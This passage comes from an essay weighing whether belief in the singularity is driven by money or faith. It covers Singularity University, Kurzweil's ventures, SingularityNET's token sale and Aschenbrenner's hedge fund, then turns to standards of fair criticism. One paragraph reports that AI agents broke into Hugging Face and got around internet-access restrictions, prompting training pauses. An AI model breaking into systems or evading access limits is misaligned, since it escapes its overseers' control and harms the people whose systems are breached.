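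In February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation of alleged misconduct at the university and reported that Google had withdrawn funding. The university's chief executive replied two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He said that Google had reduced its support for one programme because the university had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign it, and that Google was still supporting another of the university's projects. He attributed the loss of 14 jobs to the redesign. He added that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left, and that outside audits had found the university's employment practices compliant.

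Both accounts agree that Google was giving less but disagree about why. Nail said Google was open to reconsidering, but the recovery he promised didn't last. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* quotes a Bloomberg report from November 2019 that Nail was leaving after eight years and the organisation planned further job cuts. Bloomberg called this an "extended decline" and listed the lost Google grant along with allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination.

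The allegations are serious, but they are not evidence about whether AI will improve itself. The university's decline is relevant to the commercial charge because it suggests that selling the singularity was a less dependable business than critics assumed. The university was cutting staff three years before ChatGPT made AI an everyday topic, so its fortunes are also a poor guide to how fast the technology was moving.

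The university, which now calls itself Singularity, still runs courses for up to 120 people at a time and plans two for 2027, in May and October. If every place sold at full price, the two would bring in about $3.8 million, a modest sum next to the revenue of any large AI company. Nail is back as one of the teachers.

Much of the teaching has little to do with a singularity. The sample programme has sessions on food, finance, energy and national rivalries, and includes one meant to "cut through the hype" about self-driving vehicles, though another, on human biology, covers merging minds with machines. The woman who introduces executives to AI also works for a company that builds "AI co-workers", and that job gives her a more direct commercial interest than any belief about 2045 would.

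Singularity says that more than 92 percent of participants report a positive effect on their development. But the participants or their employers have just paid $15,900 for the course, and a survey of them can't show whether they learned to forecast better. The organisation could find out by collecting dated predictions from each group before and after the course and checking them a few years later.

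### Kurzweil's speeches, pills and stock picks

Kurzweil has earned a good deal from talking about the future. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) reported that he charged $25,000 a speech and had given 40 the year before, or $1 million at that rate. But he was a successful inventor before he was a paid forecaster. He sold his first major company, which made reading machines for blind people, to Xerox for $6.25 million in 1980. His music company later sold for $12 million, though it was bankrupt by then, and his speech recognition company sold for $53 million after being damaged by an accounting fraud in which he was not implicated.

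Kurzweil's supplement business is the one most closely connected to his predictions. He founded Ray & Terry's Longevity Products with the physician Terry Grossman. Kurzweil expects that medicine will soon lengthen life as fast as people age. If he is right, a few extra years now are worth almost any price, so people who share his view have much more reason to buy the pills than people who expect ordinary progress in medicine.

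The evidence that such pills lengthen life is poor. In 2024, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute reported that, among some 390,000 healthy adults followed for about two decades, those who took multivitamins every day were no less likely to die than those who didn't. The study didn't test Kurzweil's regimen, which is far more elaborate. He told O'Keefe that at 59 he had a biological age of about 40 "by most measures", but his report of his test results can't show that the pills caused them.

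Kurzweil's own habits are strong evidence that he believes in the products. O'Keefe reported that he took 230 pills a day and had weekly intravenous treatments, and PBS NewsHour later put the number of pills at 150. He would be unlikely to take tens of thousands of pills a year if he thought they were useless. His father's death from heart disease at 58 also gives him a personal reason, beyond the commercial one, to hope for longer life. Biased judgement is therefore a more plausible explanation than fraud.

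The pills don't seem to have sold very well either. Digital Agency Network's *Massive Media Teams Up With Ray Kurzweil & Terry Grossman On TRANSCEND*, a case study from the marketing agency that renamed the brand, reports that both founders had loyal followings but the old brand was failing to attract and keep new customers. The agency had an interest in making the old brand look bad, but its account suggests that fame for predicting immortality didn't guarantee sales.

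Kurzweil also started an investment company, FatKat, in 1999 to use software to find trading patterns in financial markets. Buyouts' *Khosla backs Kurzweil stock picker startup* cites a regulatory filing on a funding round that raised $2.4 million. Nearly $2 million came from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Michael Brown, a former Microsoft finance chief. By 2007 the fund had been trading for about a year. Kurzweil declined to tell O'Keefe how it was doing, citing the US financial regulator's rules, and Khosla said only that he was "a very happy investor".

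Even FatKat's full accounts would provide little evidence about the singularity. A program can succeed or fail at finding patterns in currency prices whether or not technology is accelerating and computers are about to surpass people. Investors were relying on Kurzweil's reputation for recognising patterns, which he had earned with machines that read print and understood speech.

### Sophia and the sixty-second sale

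Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, raised money from the public in December 2017. His company, SingularityNET, planned an online marketplace where AI programs could buy and sell services from one another, and it sold digital tokens called "AGI" for use there. According to the press release reproduced by FinSMEs (2017), the sale raised $36 million in less than 60 seconds. The company said it had capped individual contributions because would-be buyers wanted $361 million worth of tokens.

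The company had used Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face, to announce the sale. Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist, made Sophia, and Saudi Arabia had granted the robot citizenship two weeks earlier. Sophia ran a mixture of scripted speech, chatbot software and face tracking, but Inverse's *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter* reported that Sophia "wants to crowdfund" advanced AI, as though the robot had thought of the plan.

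In January 2018, after a news site published an interview with the robot Sophia, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". He suggested "Wizard-of-Oz AI" as a better description and accused the site of being complicit in a scam.

Goertzel had already answered this kind of criticism in an interview with *The Verge* the previous November. He said that he didn't consider Sophia's software AGI, but that it wasn't simple to build. He said most people couldn't follow a technical account of his research, but a smiling robot face made them feel that AGI might be near. Because he expected AGI within five to ten years, he thought believing it already existed was a smaller mistake than believing it would never come.

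Goertzel made the most damaging admission in any of these cases. He knew that some people overestimated the robot, thought the error useful, and took part in a promotion that relied on it. But he gave a reporter his opinion of the software before the sale. He was also sincerely optimistic about AGI, which made it easier for him to tolerate a false impression of the robot.

Goertzel's private aims seem to match his public ones. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, a short note on his website, he credits the token sale to "6 months of hard work on PR, fundraising, tokenomic design and legalese" and is delighted that he has "finally" found significant funding for his AGI work. This suggests that he wanted the money for AGI research rather than inventing an interest in AGI to raise money, though his motives did not change the risk that token buyers took.

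### A hedge fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee in his early twenties, made a much larger bet. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AI would soon automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He then started a hedge fund with the same name. Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that the fund grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years.

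Fortune (2025) found former colleagues of Aschenbrenner who thought he was a lucky novice "repackaging hype into a hedge fund pitch". His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the fund was a "theory of change", a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice among financiers. On Douglas's account, he wanted the money so that people would listen to his forecast, while critics think he promoted the forecast to raise money. He may have had both motives, and the size of the fund doesn't help to distinguish them.

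In July 2026 the fund lost 67 percent, according to Financial Express's *‘Very expensive scars’*. It had borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies such as SanDisk, SK Hynix and CoreWeave, which supply memory chips and computing power for AI. Several of its main holdings fell by half or more. At the end of the month it had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to a rival, Citadel, at a steep discount.

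Borrowing explains how a fall in share prices nearly brought down Aschenbrenner's fund. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth $133. The fund still owes $100, so the investors have $33 left, a loss of 67 percent. If the shares fall by half, the investors have nothing. Aschenbrenner's fund also bet against some companies, so its real position was more complicated. Borrowing had also magnified its earlier gains.

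The losses don't refute the essay. An investor can be right that AI will transform the economy and still pay too much for shares in the companies that supply it, or run out of money before the prices recover. For the same reason, the earlier gains didn't confirm an intelligence explosion, which nobody had yet observed. The episode is evidence against deliberate deception, since a man who thought his forecast was false would be unlikely to risk his career on it so recklessly, although most of the money belonged to other people.

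Aschenbrenner told investors that he took full responsibility. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the after-fee loss for the whole third quarter, so the fund recovered hardly anything in August and September. The fund kept its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic.

### What the AI companies gain

Altman declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. OpenAI's valuation in March was $852 billion. At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Critics connect Altman's declaration with the company's fundraising.

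The timing proves little, however. Since early 2025 OpenAI has raised money, sold shares or been reported to be seeking investment about once every six months, so any remark Altman made in that period would have fallen within about three months of one of these events. To show that he was trying to raise OpenAI's price, a critic would have to find that his statements shortly before such events were bolder than those he made at other times. AI stocks were also falling throughout the month in which he spoke, so if he hoped to impress the stock market, he was not succeeding.

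A better reason for suspicion is how much OpenAI's value depends on future growth. In September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Investors would be paying about twenty times that, which makes sense only if they expect enormous growth. A claim that history has reached a turning point encourages that expectation. Since Altman didn't define the singularity, nobody can hold him to the claim, so it carries less risk for him than a forecast of next year's profits would.

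Defenders reply that the revenue is real, since customers don't pay tens of billions of dollars for a myth. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had also passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and annualised, which typically means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not what the company earned over a year. A company whose monthly revenue climbed steadily from $2 billion to $5.8 billion over a year could announce an annualised rate of about $70 billion after taking in about $47 billion.

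Even with that discount, the growth is extraordinary and shows that the companies sell more than promises. It is less clear whether their customers profit. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents widely, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to publish a disappointing number.

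The 37 percent figure is a share of companies, so it could have stayed the same even if those companies gained much more than they did a year earlier. Others may have passed their savings on to customers through lower prices. Still, a skeptic can fairly say that many buyers are paying for AI in the hope of future gains, and that the AI companies' revenue could fall quickly if those buyers lose hope.

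After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI, up from $410 billion in 2025. Executives who commit such sums probably believe that demand will come, but the commitment also gives them a strong reason to keep believing it. The spending is therefore at least as consistent with sincere bias as with sound judgement. It is least consistent with deliberate deception, because companies would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to support a claim they knew was false.

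### Early believers and costly pauses

Several of the people who now run AI companies held these views before there was much money in them. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, two years before he and Hassabis founded DeepMind. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Good also had no product to sell when he wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965.

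This is a good answer to the claim that the founders made up the singularity to attract investors, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect. Many people had strong opinions about AI in 2010, and investors later gave billions to some who thought it would change everything. Those who expected a useful but ordinary technology had less reason to ask for billions and less chance of getting them. So the people at the top of the industry would be unusually fervent even if none of them had ever adjusted an opinion for money.

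Defenders also point to what the companies gave up in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until late August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably stay within its limits.

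A company that warned about danger only to seem impressive would have preferred to keep talking and release the product. The pauses lost time in a race with competitors, so they are better evidence of sincerity than any essay. But they followed real break-ins and came while a US senator and federal officials were investigating, so a company concerned only with lawsuits, regulation and its reputation might also have paused.

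The pauses are also evidence only that OpenAI and Anthropic took the misbehaviour of their present systems seriously, which does not imply that they expected AI to outgrow human understanding. A bank worried about a software fault could shut the software down for two weeks without expecting any such thing.

### Danger as advertisement

Some critics think that the warnings are part of the sales pitch. They reason that a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, so investors may want a share of it. James O'Sullivan argued along these lines in *Noema* in December 2025. Ball makes a subtler case in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026). He thinks that Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't comprehend, and that the danger is then taken as evidence of their genius. He adds that the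 companies' leaders have been so successful that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

So Ball accuses them of self-deception, which fits the evidence from the pauses much better than fraud does. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ball is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such estimates come from and instead assumed that the people who build the technology must know best.

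That complaint about journalists is sound, because Hubinger's figure didn't come from any tested method, and knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what will happen to humanity.

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to defend. The industry may have amplified a fear that suited it, but it didn't start the fear. Ball's own examples count against his claim, since they include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI, and Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the risks. Coxon resigned too. It would be strange for people to give up jobs at AI companies to talk about extinction if such talk were advertising.

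In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, warned critics about "criti-hype", his term for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product but calls the result frightening instead of wonderful. A critic who writes that a chatbot will soon manipulate whole nations, for example, may do more for the company's reputation than a press release would.

Vinsel's point suggests a useful test for any criticism, which is whether it would still matter if the product worked badly. A complaint about invented legal cases would still matter, but a warning that machines will soon rule the world depends on the companies' most ambitious claims, though it could still be correct if those claims are. Yudkowsky's argument, for instance, doesn't rest on the companies' marketing, and showing that it flatters them doesn't refute it.

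### The critics' own interests

The critics also earn money from this dispute. Marcus writes a newsletter and books about the failings of AI, and would have less to sell if he changed his mind. Ball is a professional writer. Modis founded a consulting firm that uses S-curves to forecast for businesses. Brooks has started several robot companies, whose careful engineering compares better when rivals' claims are discredited. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to develop an alternative to the language models he criticises. Allen paid for a brain research institute whose importance depends partly on the brain being hard to understand. Yudkowsky's institute relies on donations, which probably increase when people are more alarmed about AI.

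These sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's. The difference affects how far each side can spread its message more than it affects any one person's judgement. A writer who lives on subscriptions to a skeptical newsletter may find it as hard to praise a new model as an executive does to admit that one has disappointed.

A financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't refute the claim. If it did, the critics' claims would be refuted along with the advocates', and people with no stake in AI would have to settle the question without hearing from most of those who understand it. When Anthropic uses its own model to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, readers should want outsiders to repeat the exercise. Anthropic also reports that Claude made a training program run 52 times as fast. Anyone with the program and the right computer could time it, and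 financial interests wouldn't affect the result.

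## The charge of religion and the rules of fair criticism

Some critics think faith explains belief in the singularity better than money does. Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, finds "clear religious undertones" in talk of all-knowing machines, a day of sudden change and an escape from the body. Advocates reply that a prediction can sound religious and still come true. Each side also accuses the other of arguing unfairly, and these complaints suggest what a fair argument about the singularity would look like.

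### Cult, apocalypse and eugenics

In his 2010 essay for Scientific American, John Horgan called the singularity movement a "cult" and one of its conferences "a revival meeting for the faithful". He was answering a long *New York Times* feature on Kurzweil, which he thought treated the singularity as credible because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan wrote that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more likely. He was right, but this only removes a bad reason for believing in the singularity. His scientific case against it was that biologists kept finding more complexity in genes and brains, and that medicine had seen few benefits ten years after the first draft of the human genome.

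The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci looked at the resemblance more closely in his book *Apocalyptic AI*, also from 2010. He compared popular books by Kurzweil, Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers felt trapped in a bad world and in weak bodies, and expected to enter a better world soon in better bodies. He also argued that such promises help AI researchers win prestige and funding. Geraci's comparison helps explain the story's appeal, but it can't show whether a computer could run a copy of a brain.

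In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues made the more serious charge that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that people hold it on faith without adequate reasons. A critic can establish this only by examining the reasons believers give. If those reasons are bad, calling the belief a religion adds little to the criticism.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI has roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, and traced people and ideas from one to another. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, was a prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Fisher and Severini summarise the argument as a claim that enthusiasm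 for these technologies rests less on science than on an ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

An idea's origins can't refute it, though. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which scientists of every political persuasion still use. Gebru and Torres make a stronger case about values. If a few people get to decide what counts as an improved human being, it matters where they got their standards. That is a reason to ask who controls AI and who benefits, whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything also doesn't depend on history.

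The seven movements also include people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, while Yudkowsky wants AI companies to stop.

Critics who call singularity advocacy religious can point to Kurzweil's own language. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) describes evolution as progress towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, observes that people have imagined God as having these qualities without limit, and calls evolution "a spiritual direction". According to Fisher and Severini, he traces the law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and treats the spread of order as the "purpose" of technological change. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet."

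Kurzweil's argument from the price of computing would be just as strong if he had never mentioned God. But Fisher and Severini think that his belief in a cosmic purpose lets him call the singularity inevitable, whereas Bostrom, for instance, calls superintelligence only likely. If so, Kurzweil is using that belief in place of evidence, and critics are entitled to object to it.

### Why weak evidence persuades

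A critic who points out that Kurzweil is afraid of dying hasn't shown that he will die, because wanting something to happen doesn't make it less likely. People who feared smallpox wanted a vaccine, and the vaccine worked.

Critics can answer that the fear explains why intelligent people find weak evidence convincing. Someone who hopes to live forever may examine a hopeful graph less carefully than a discouraging one. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible case. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. It couldn't, but in 2024, at 76, he was still promising audiences much longer lives. Wishful thinking would explain his confidence, but so would a sincere belief that the trend was sound and only the date was wrong.

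Wishful thinking is a useful explanation for a belief only after a critic has shown by other means that the evidence is weak. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the critic uses the believers' wishful thinking to show that the evidence is weak, and the weak evidence to show that they are thinking wishfully. The explanation also doesn't seem to hold for forecasters in general, since the test of ages and predicted dates found no sign that older people expect AI sooner.

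Advocates explain their critics' beliefs in the same way. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil suggests that people resist the idea of intelligent machines as they once resisted Copernicus and Darwin, because it threatens their sense of being special. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton thinks temperament separates AI's optimists from its pessimists, and that he attributes some of his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Almost any belief, true or false, has a psychological explanation of this kind.

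### Lanier and Kurzweil

Jaron Lanier also used the language of religion, but he worried mainly about the influence of the people who build technology. *One Half a Manifesto*, his essay published on the website Edge in 2000, attacked a dogma he called "cybernetic totalism". He warned that it could change human experience more than any earlier ideology, religion or political system, largely because the makers of powerful technologies were "true believers". He identified five beliefs that lead up to a "new eschatology", or doctrine of the end of the world, including the belief that patterns of information provide the best way to understand reality.

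Soon afterwards he and Kurzweil happened to speak one after the other at an event in Atlanta, and he added a postscript on Kurzweil (2000), which raised his suspicion that Kurzweil chose points to fit his curves.

In his July 2001 reply, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important although nobody can measure it, but complained that Lanier had misdescribed his views, including his dates. Lanier had written that Kurzweil expected the singularity a quarter of the way into the century, with a "new criticality" around 2020. Kurzweil said he expected affordable hardware as powerful as a brain by 2020, the software around 2030, and the singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He was using "singularity" here to mean the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. Anyone who relied on Lanier's version would now count the singularity as a failed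 forecast, at least fourteen years before Kurzweil's own date.

They disagreed mainly about software. Lanier argued that computers were getting faster without getting better in the ways that counted, since large programs remained "unwieldy" and "brittle". Kurzweil told him to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also pointed out that a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001.

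Those are good examples of progress, but Kurzweil conceded a lot in his general estimate. He thought that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processors' value for money doubled every year. Over 24 years, the first would rise 16-fold and the second nearly 17-million-fold, so Lanier was right that the two were moving at very different speeds. Kurzweil answered with his plan to reverse-engineer the brain, and complained that Lanier had not mentioned it. To show that Kurzweil had no route to the software, Lanier needed to address that plan.

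Other advocates reacted to Lanier very differently. A writer for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, summarised his argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded", but admitted that this was uncharitable. Anders Sandberg (2000), a transhumanist writing to a mailing list, took Lanier's target to be an unconsidered ideology of technological salvation. He partly agreed, saying that an awful lot of writing on the subject was badly thought out, including some of his own. Sandberg's version is more useful to both sides because advocates who answer it are answering something Lanier believed.

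### Failures of imagination

Kurzweil often accuses critics of an "argument from incredulity", which is to conclude that something can't happen because they can't imagine it. The New Atlantis (2009), covering a talk he gave that year, agreed that the argument is weak and that events have often proved it wrong. In the talk, Kurzweil gave examples of things computers now did that critics had said they never would.

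He had given Lanier a good example of how imagination fails. In 1985, he said, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. Finishing would have taken 10,000 years at a constant speed, but if the amount they read doubled every year, they would finish during the fourteenth year.

Kurzweil attributes such doubts to "engineer's pessimism", in which experts become so absorbed in today's difficulties that they can't see how quickly tools will improve. This explains how an expert might go wrong but doesn't show that the expert is wrong, so it has the same weakness as the charge of religion. Fusion power researchers have had the opposite experience since the 1950s, as the difficulties have repeatedly lasted longer than they hoped. Finding out whether a particular problem will resemble the genome or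 fusion requires examining that problem.

A charge of incredulity can also hide a real argument. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil cites the chemist Richard Smalley as an example of incredulity because Smalley dismissed robots in the bloodstream as "silly". Kurzweil discusses Smalley's chemical objections elsewhere in the book, but a reader who saw only the charge of incredulity might think Smalley had none.

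Advocates can make the opposite mistake and assume that a plan will work because they can't think of an obstacle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the "argument from absence of counterarguments" and says it gets weaker the further ahead people look.

### Unread books

Allen and Greaves named their 2011 article after Kurzweil's 2005 book, but in *Kurzweil Responds* he complained that they appeared not to have read it. They cited only his 2001 essay, and he had written the book to answer the objections that the essay provoked. The complaint is fair, because the book contains a long chapter of replies, including some on software and the complexity of the brain, Allen and Greaves's main subjects. But they could still have been right about the brain even if they overlooked his answers.

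Kurzweil had made much the same complaint about Kevin Shapiro, a neuroscience researcher who reviewed the book for *Commentary* in December 2005. In a letter to the magazine, Kurzweil objected that Shapiro repeated criticisms the book had already answered. Shapiro responded that some people sell a theory by offering so many bad arguments that nobody has the time or expertise to refute them all.

Both complaints describe a real problem. A critic shouldn't present an old objection as if nobody had replied to it, but "it's in my book" is a weak answer to a critic who has read the reply and found it poor. It would be fairer for the critic to say which reply fails and for the author to cite the page the critic missed.

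The rest of the correspondence shows why specific claims help. Kurzweil wrote that Google's Arabic–English program translated about as well as professional human translators. Shapiro replied that it scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 was equivalent to a human translation. A person wouldn't normally score 1 either, because such scales measure how closely the wording matches sample translations, and two good translators rarely choose the same words. So the score didn't mean the program was half as good as a person, but Kurzweil had offered no measurement.

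Shapiro also wrote that language can't be reduced to simple pattern recognition. Because he named the ability he thought was out of reach, readers can see that language models have made his claim much harder to defend. He credited Kurzweil with being specific too, saying that the one great virtue of Kurzweil's predictions was that they came with dates.

Advocates have asked for better opponents. Aaron Saenz did so in his reply to Horgan on Singularity Hub, a website with ties to Singularity University. Those ties gave him an interest in the outcome, but his complaint was fair, since Horgan had spent much of his essay on labels. The New Atlantis made a similar complaint about Kurzweil, saying that he answers common misconceptions and "doesn't engage the smartest critics at the highest level".

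### Aaronson's long timetable

Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, is close to the critic Saenz wanted. He had just read Kurzweil's 2005 book and found Kurzweil humane and occasionally wise. He agreed that ending death would be good, that people may improve on nature, and that machines that asked for rights with wit and originality should have them. He also accepted that uploading and superintelligent AI are compatible with the known laws of physics, but he doubted that they would come by 2045, or even by 2300.

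His main reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they had to settle first. As a mathematician, he was used to problems that he could state perfectly but had no idea how to solve. Mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, but he thought that even the best of them could say little beforehand about how long it would take. He added that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. His own experience of AI research also suggested that the field had exciting results but a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

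Aaronson also gave some weight to the Doomsday argument. If every civilisation doubled its population each generation until it destroyed itself, about half of all the people who ever lived would belong to the last generation, and seven eighths to the last three. Someone born into a crowded, growing world should therefore not be too surprised if the end is near. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism, and it depends on assuming that civilisations usually grow until they destroy themselves.

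Aaronson rejects the strong form of Vinge's horizon, in which future minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, so he concludes that people could still follow the history of much faster minds, but only by "playing it in extreme slow motion". That may be true in principle, but it isn't very reassuring. If a mind thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, replaying one day of its thoughts at human speed would take 27 years, so nobody could use that method to predict what it would do next week.

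Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the essay, accusing Aaronson of "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. Wilbur Wright, for example, recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. But Yudkowsky chose two inventions that succeeded, and many other things that looked fifty years away really were. His examples show that a sense of difficulty is a poor guide to dates, but not that it usually leads people to overestimate how long an invention will take.

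The reply is effective against Aaronson's guess that the goal is centuries or millennia away. It is less effective against the rest of his essay, where he says that nobody can see how far off the goal is, a point on which the two men agree.

### Five questions for critics and advocates

These exchanges suggest five questions to ask about any argument for or against the singularity:

1. Which sense of "singularity" does the writer mean?
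2. Does the writer answer the strongest version of the opposing view, preferably in its author's own words?
3. Which premise does the writer think is false?
4. What evidence would change the writer's mind?
5. Does the writer keep people's motives apart from the truth of what they say?

A LessWrong review of *The Singularity Is Near* shows why critics need to ask what an advocate means by "singularity". The reviewer finds Kurzweil's version vaguer than earlier ones because the book describes a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. A critic of superintelligence might not address that claim, and Altman's 2026 declaration left the term undefined, which gave critics even less to respond to.

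Two critics and two advocates get mixed results.

| | Horgan, 2010 | Aaronson, 2008 | Kurzweil to Lanier, 2001 | Yudkowsky to Aaronson, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the sense | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the strongest version | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Names the false premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says what would change his mind | No | No | Partly | No |
| Keeps motive apart from truth | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

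Horgan names a clear premise, that the brain is simple enough to reverse-engineer soon, and quotes Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome. But he leaves out the role that Kurzweil gives to learning. He also says that all singularity predictions involve immortality, which isn't true of Good's intelligence explosion. He doesn't say how many new treatments would make him reconsider, so it is unclear what he should conclude from the first gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease, which regulators approved in 2023. He does worst on motive, where he found Kurzweil "all too sincere" in 2008 but ends by wondering whether Kurzweil now says such things only to sell books, lectures and supplements.

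Aaronson follows the rules of fair criticism best. When a commenter mocked Kurzweil for expecting a singularity from merely exponential growth, Aaronson defended Kurzweil, explaining that the idea might make sense if the explosions of growth came ever closer together. He also admitted that emotion coloured his own outlook as much as it did Kurzweil's. He wrote that people should give reasons that are "open to refutation and revision", but didn't say what would refute his own. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, presumably because recent progress had made the subject seem more urgent to him.

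Kurzweil quotes Lanier often and says exactly where he disagrees. But on the choice of data points, he mostly defends the easy claim that computing has become cheaper. He gets partial credit on evidence because he gives dates, although he doesn't say he would abandon the theory if they passed. His diagnosis of "engineer's pessimism" concerns Lanier's psychology, but he supports it with examples that readers can check.

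Yudkowsky insists that people distinguish the meanings of "singularity", and he attacks a specific premise, that AI must be far away because it seems hard. But he treats Aaronson's reluctant guess as a confident forecast. He also doesn't say what would persuade him that AI is a long way off, and his argument makes that hard to say, because he thinks a breakthrough can look remote until just before it happens.

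None of the four clearly says what would change his mind. This is probably the hardest of the five questions to answer, because an honest answer tells opponents how to win the argument.

### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini think the burden of proof falls most heavily on people who call the transformation inevitable. They say anyone who argues that AGI is coming soon must show that nonbiological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three, and Fisher and Severini think that takes something closer to faith than to science.

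Arithmetic supports them. If the three claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 51 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all three, someone would have to be more than 98 percent sure of each.

However, their list fits Kurzweil better than it fits Good. A defender of Good must instead show that the returns to research are high enough, and the measurements needed to show this are still poor.

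The same rule applies to confident critics. Modis called one of his papers *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, and that claim needs as much proof as the claim that it must happen. Allen and Greaves had less to prove because they argued only that it wouldn't happen by 2045. Critics such as Boden, who decline to forecast, have the least to prove, but they also give the least help to people planning for the future.

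Kurzweil's position on inevitability isn't entirely clear. In his reply to Lanier, he said he didn't think "any particular story is inevitable", only that evolution would continue to accelerate exponentially. Yet Fisher and Severini cite an interview from the same year in which he called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Even in the more modest reply, he treated the acceleration as certain, which is the claim his critics dispute most.

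Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. If governments and companies think AGI is certain to arrive, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do. Their investments could then make AGI arrive sooner without making the original argument for inevitability any stronger. Fisher and Severini also blame universities, because scholars who could have examined these long-range claims often dismissed them and left the debate to the technology industry.

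Müller gives the main reason for studying the subject even without proof. He thinks that people who find a singularity very unlikely could be wrong, and that the consequences could be great enough to make it worth discussing. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill everyone has the same expected death toll as an event certain to kill about eight million people.

But the result depends on the one-in-a-thousand chance. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be about eight people, and someone could assign a chance that small to countless imaginary catastrophes. An advocate therefore has to give some reason to think the probability is more than negligible. Müller also mentions opponents who would rather concentrate on the smaller problems of existing AI systems.

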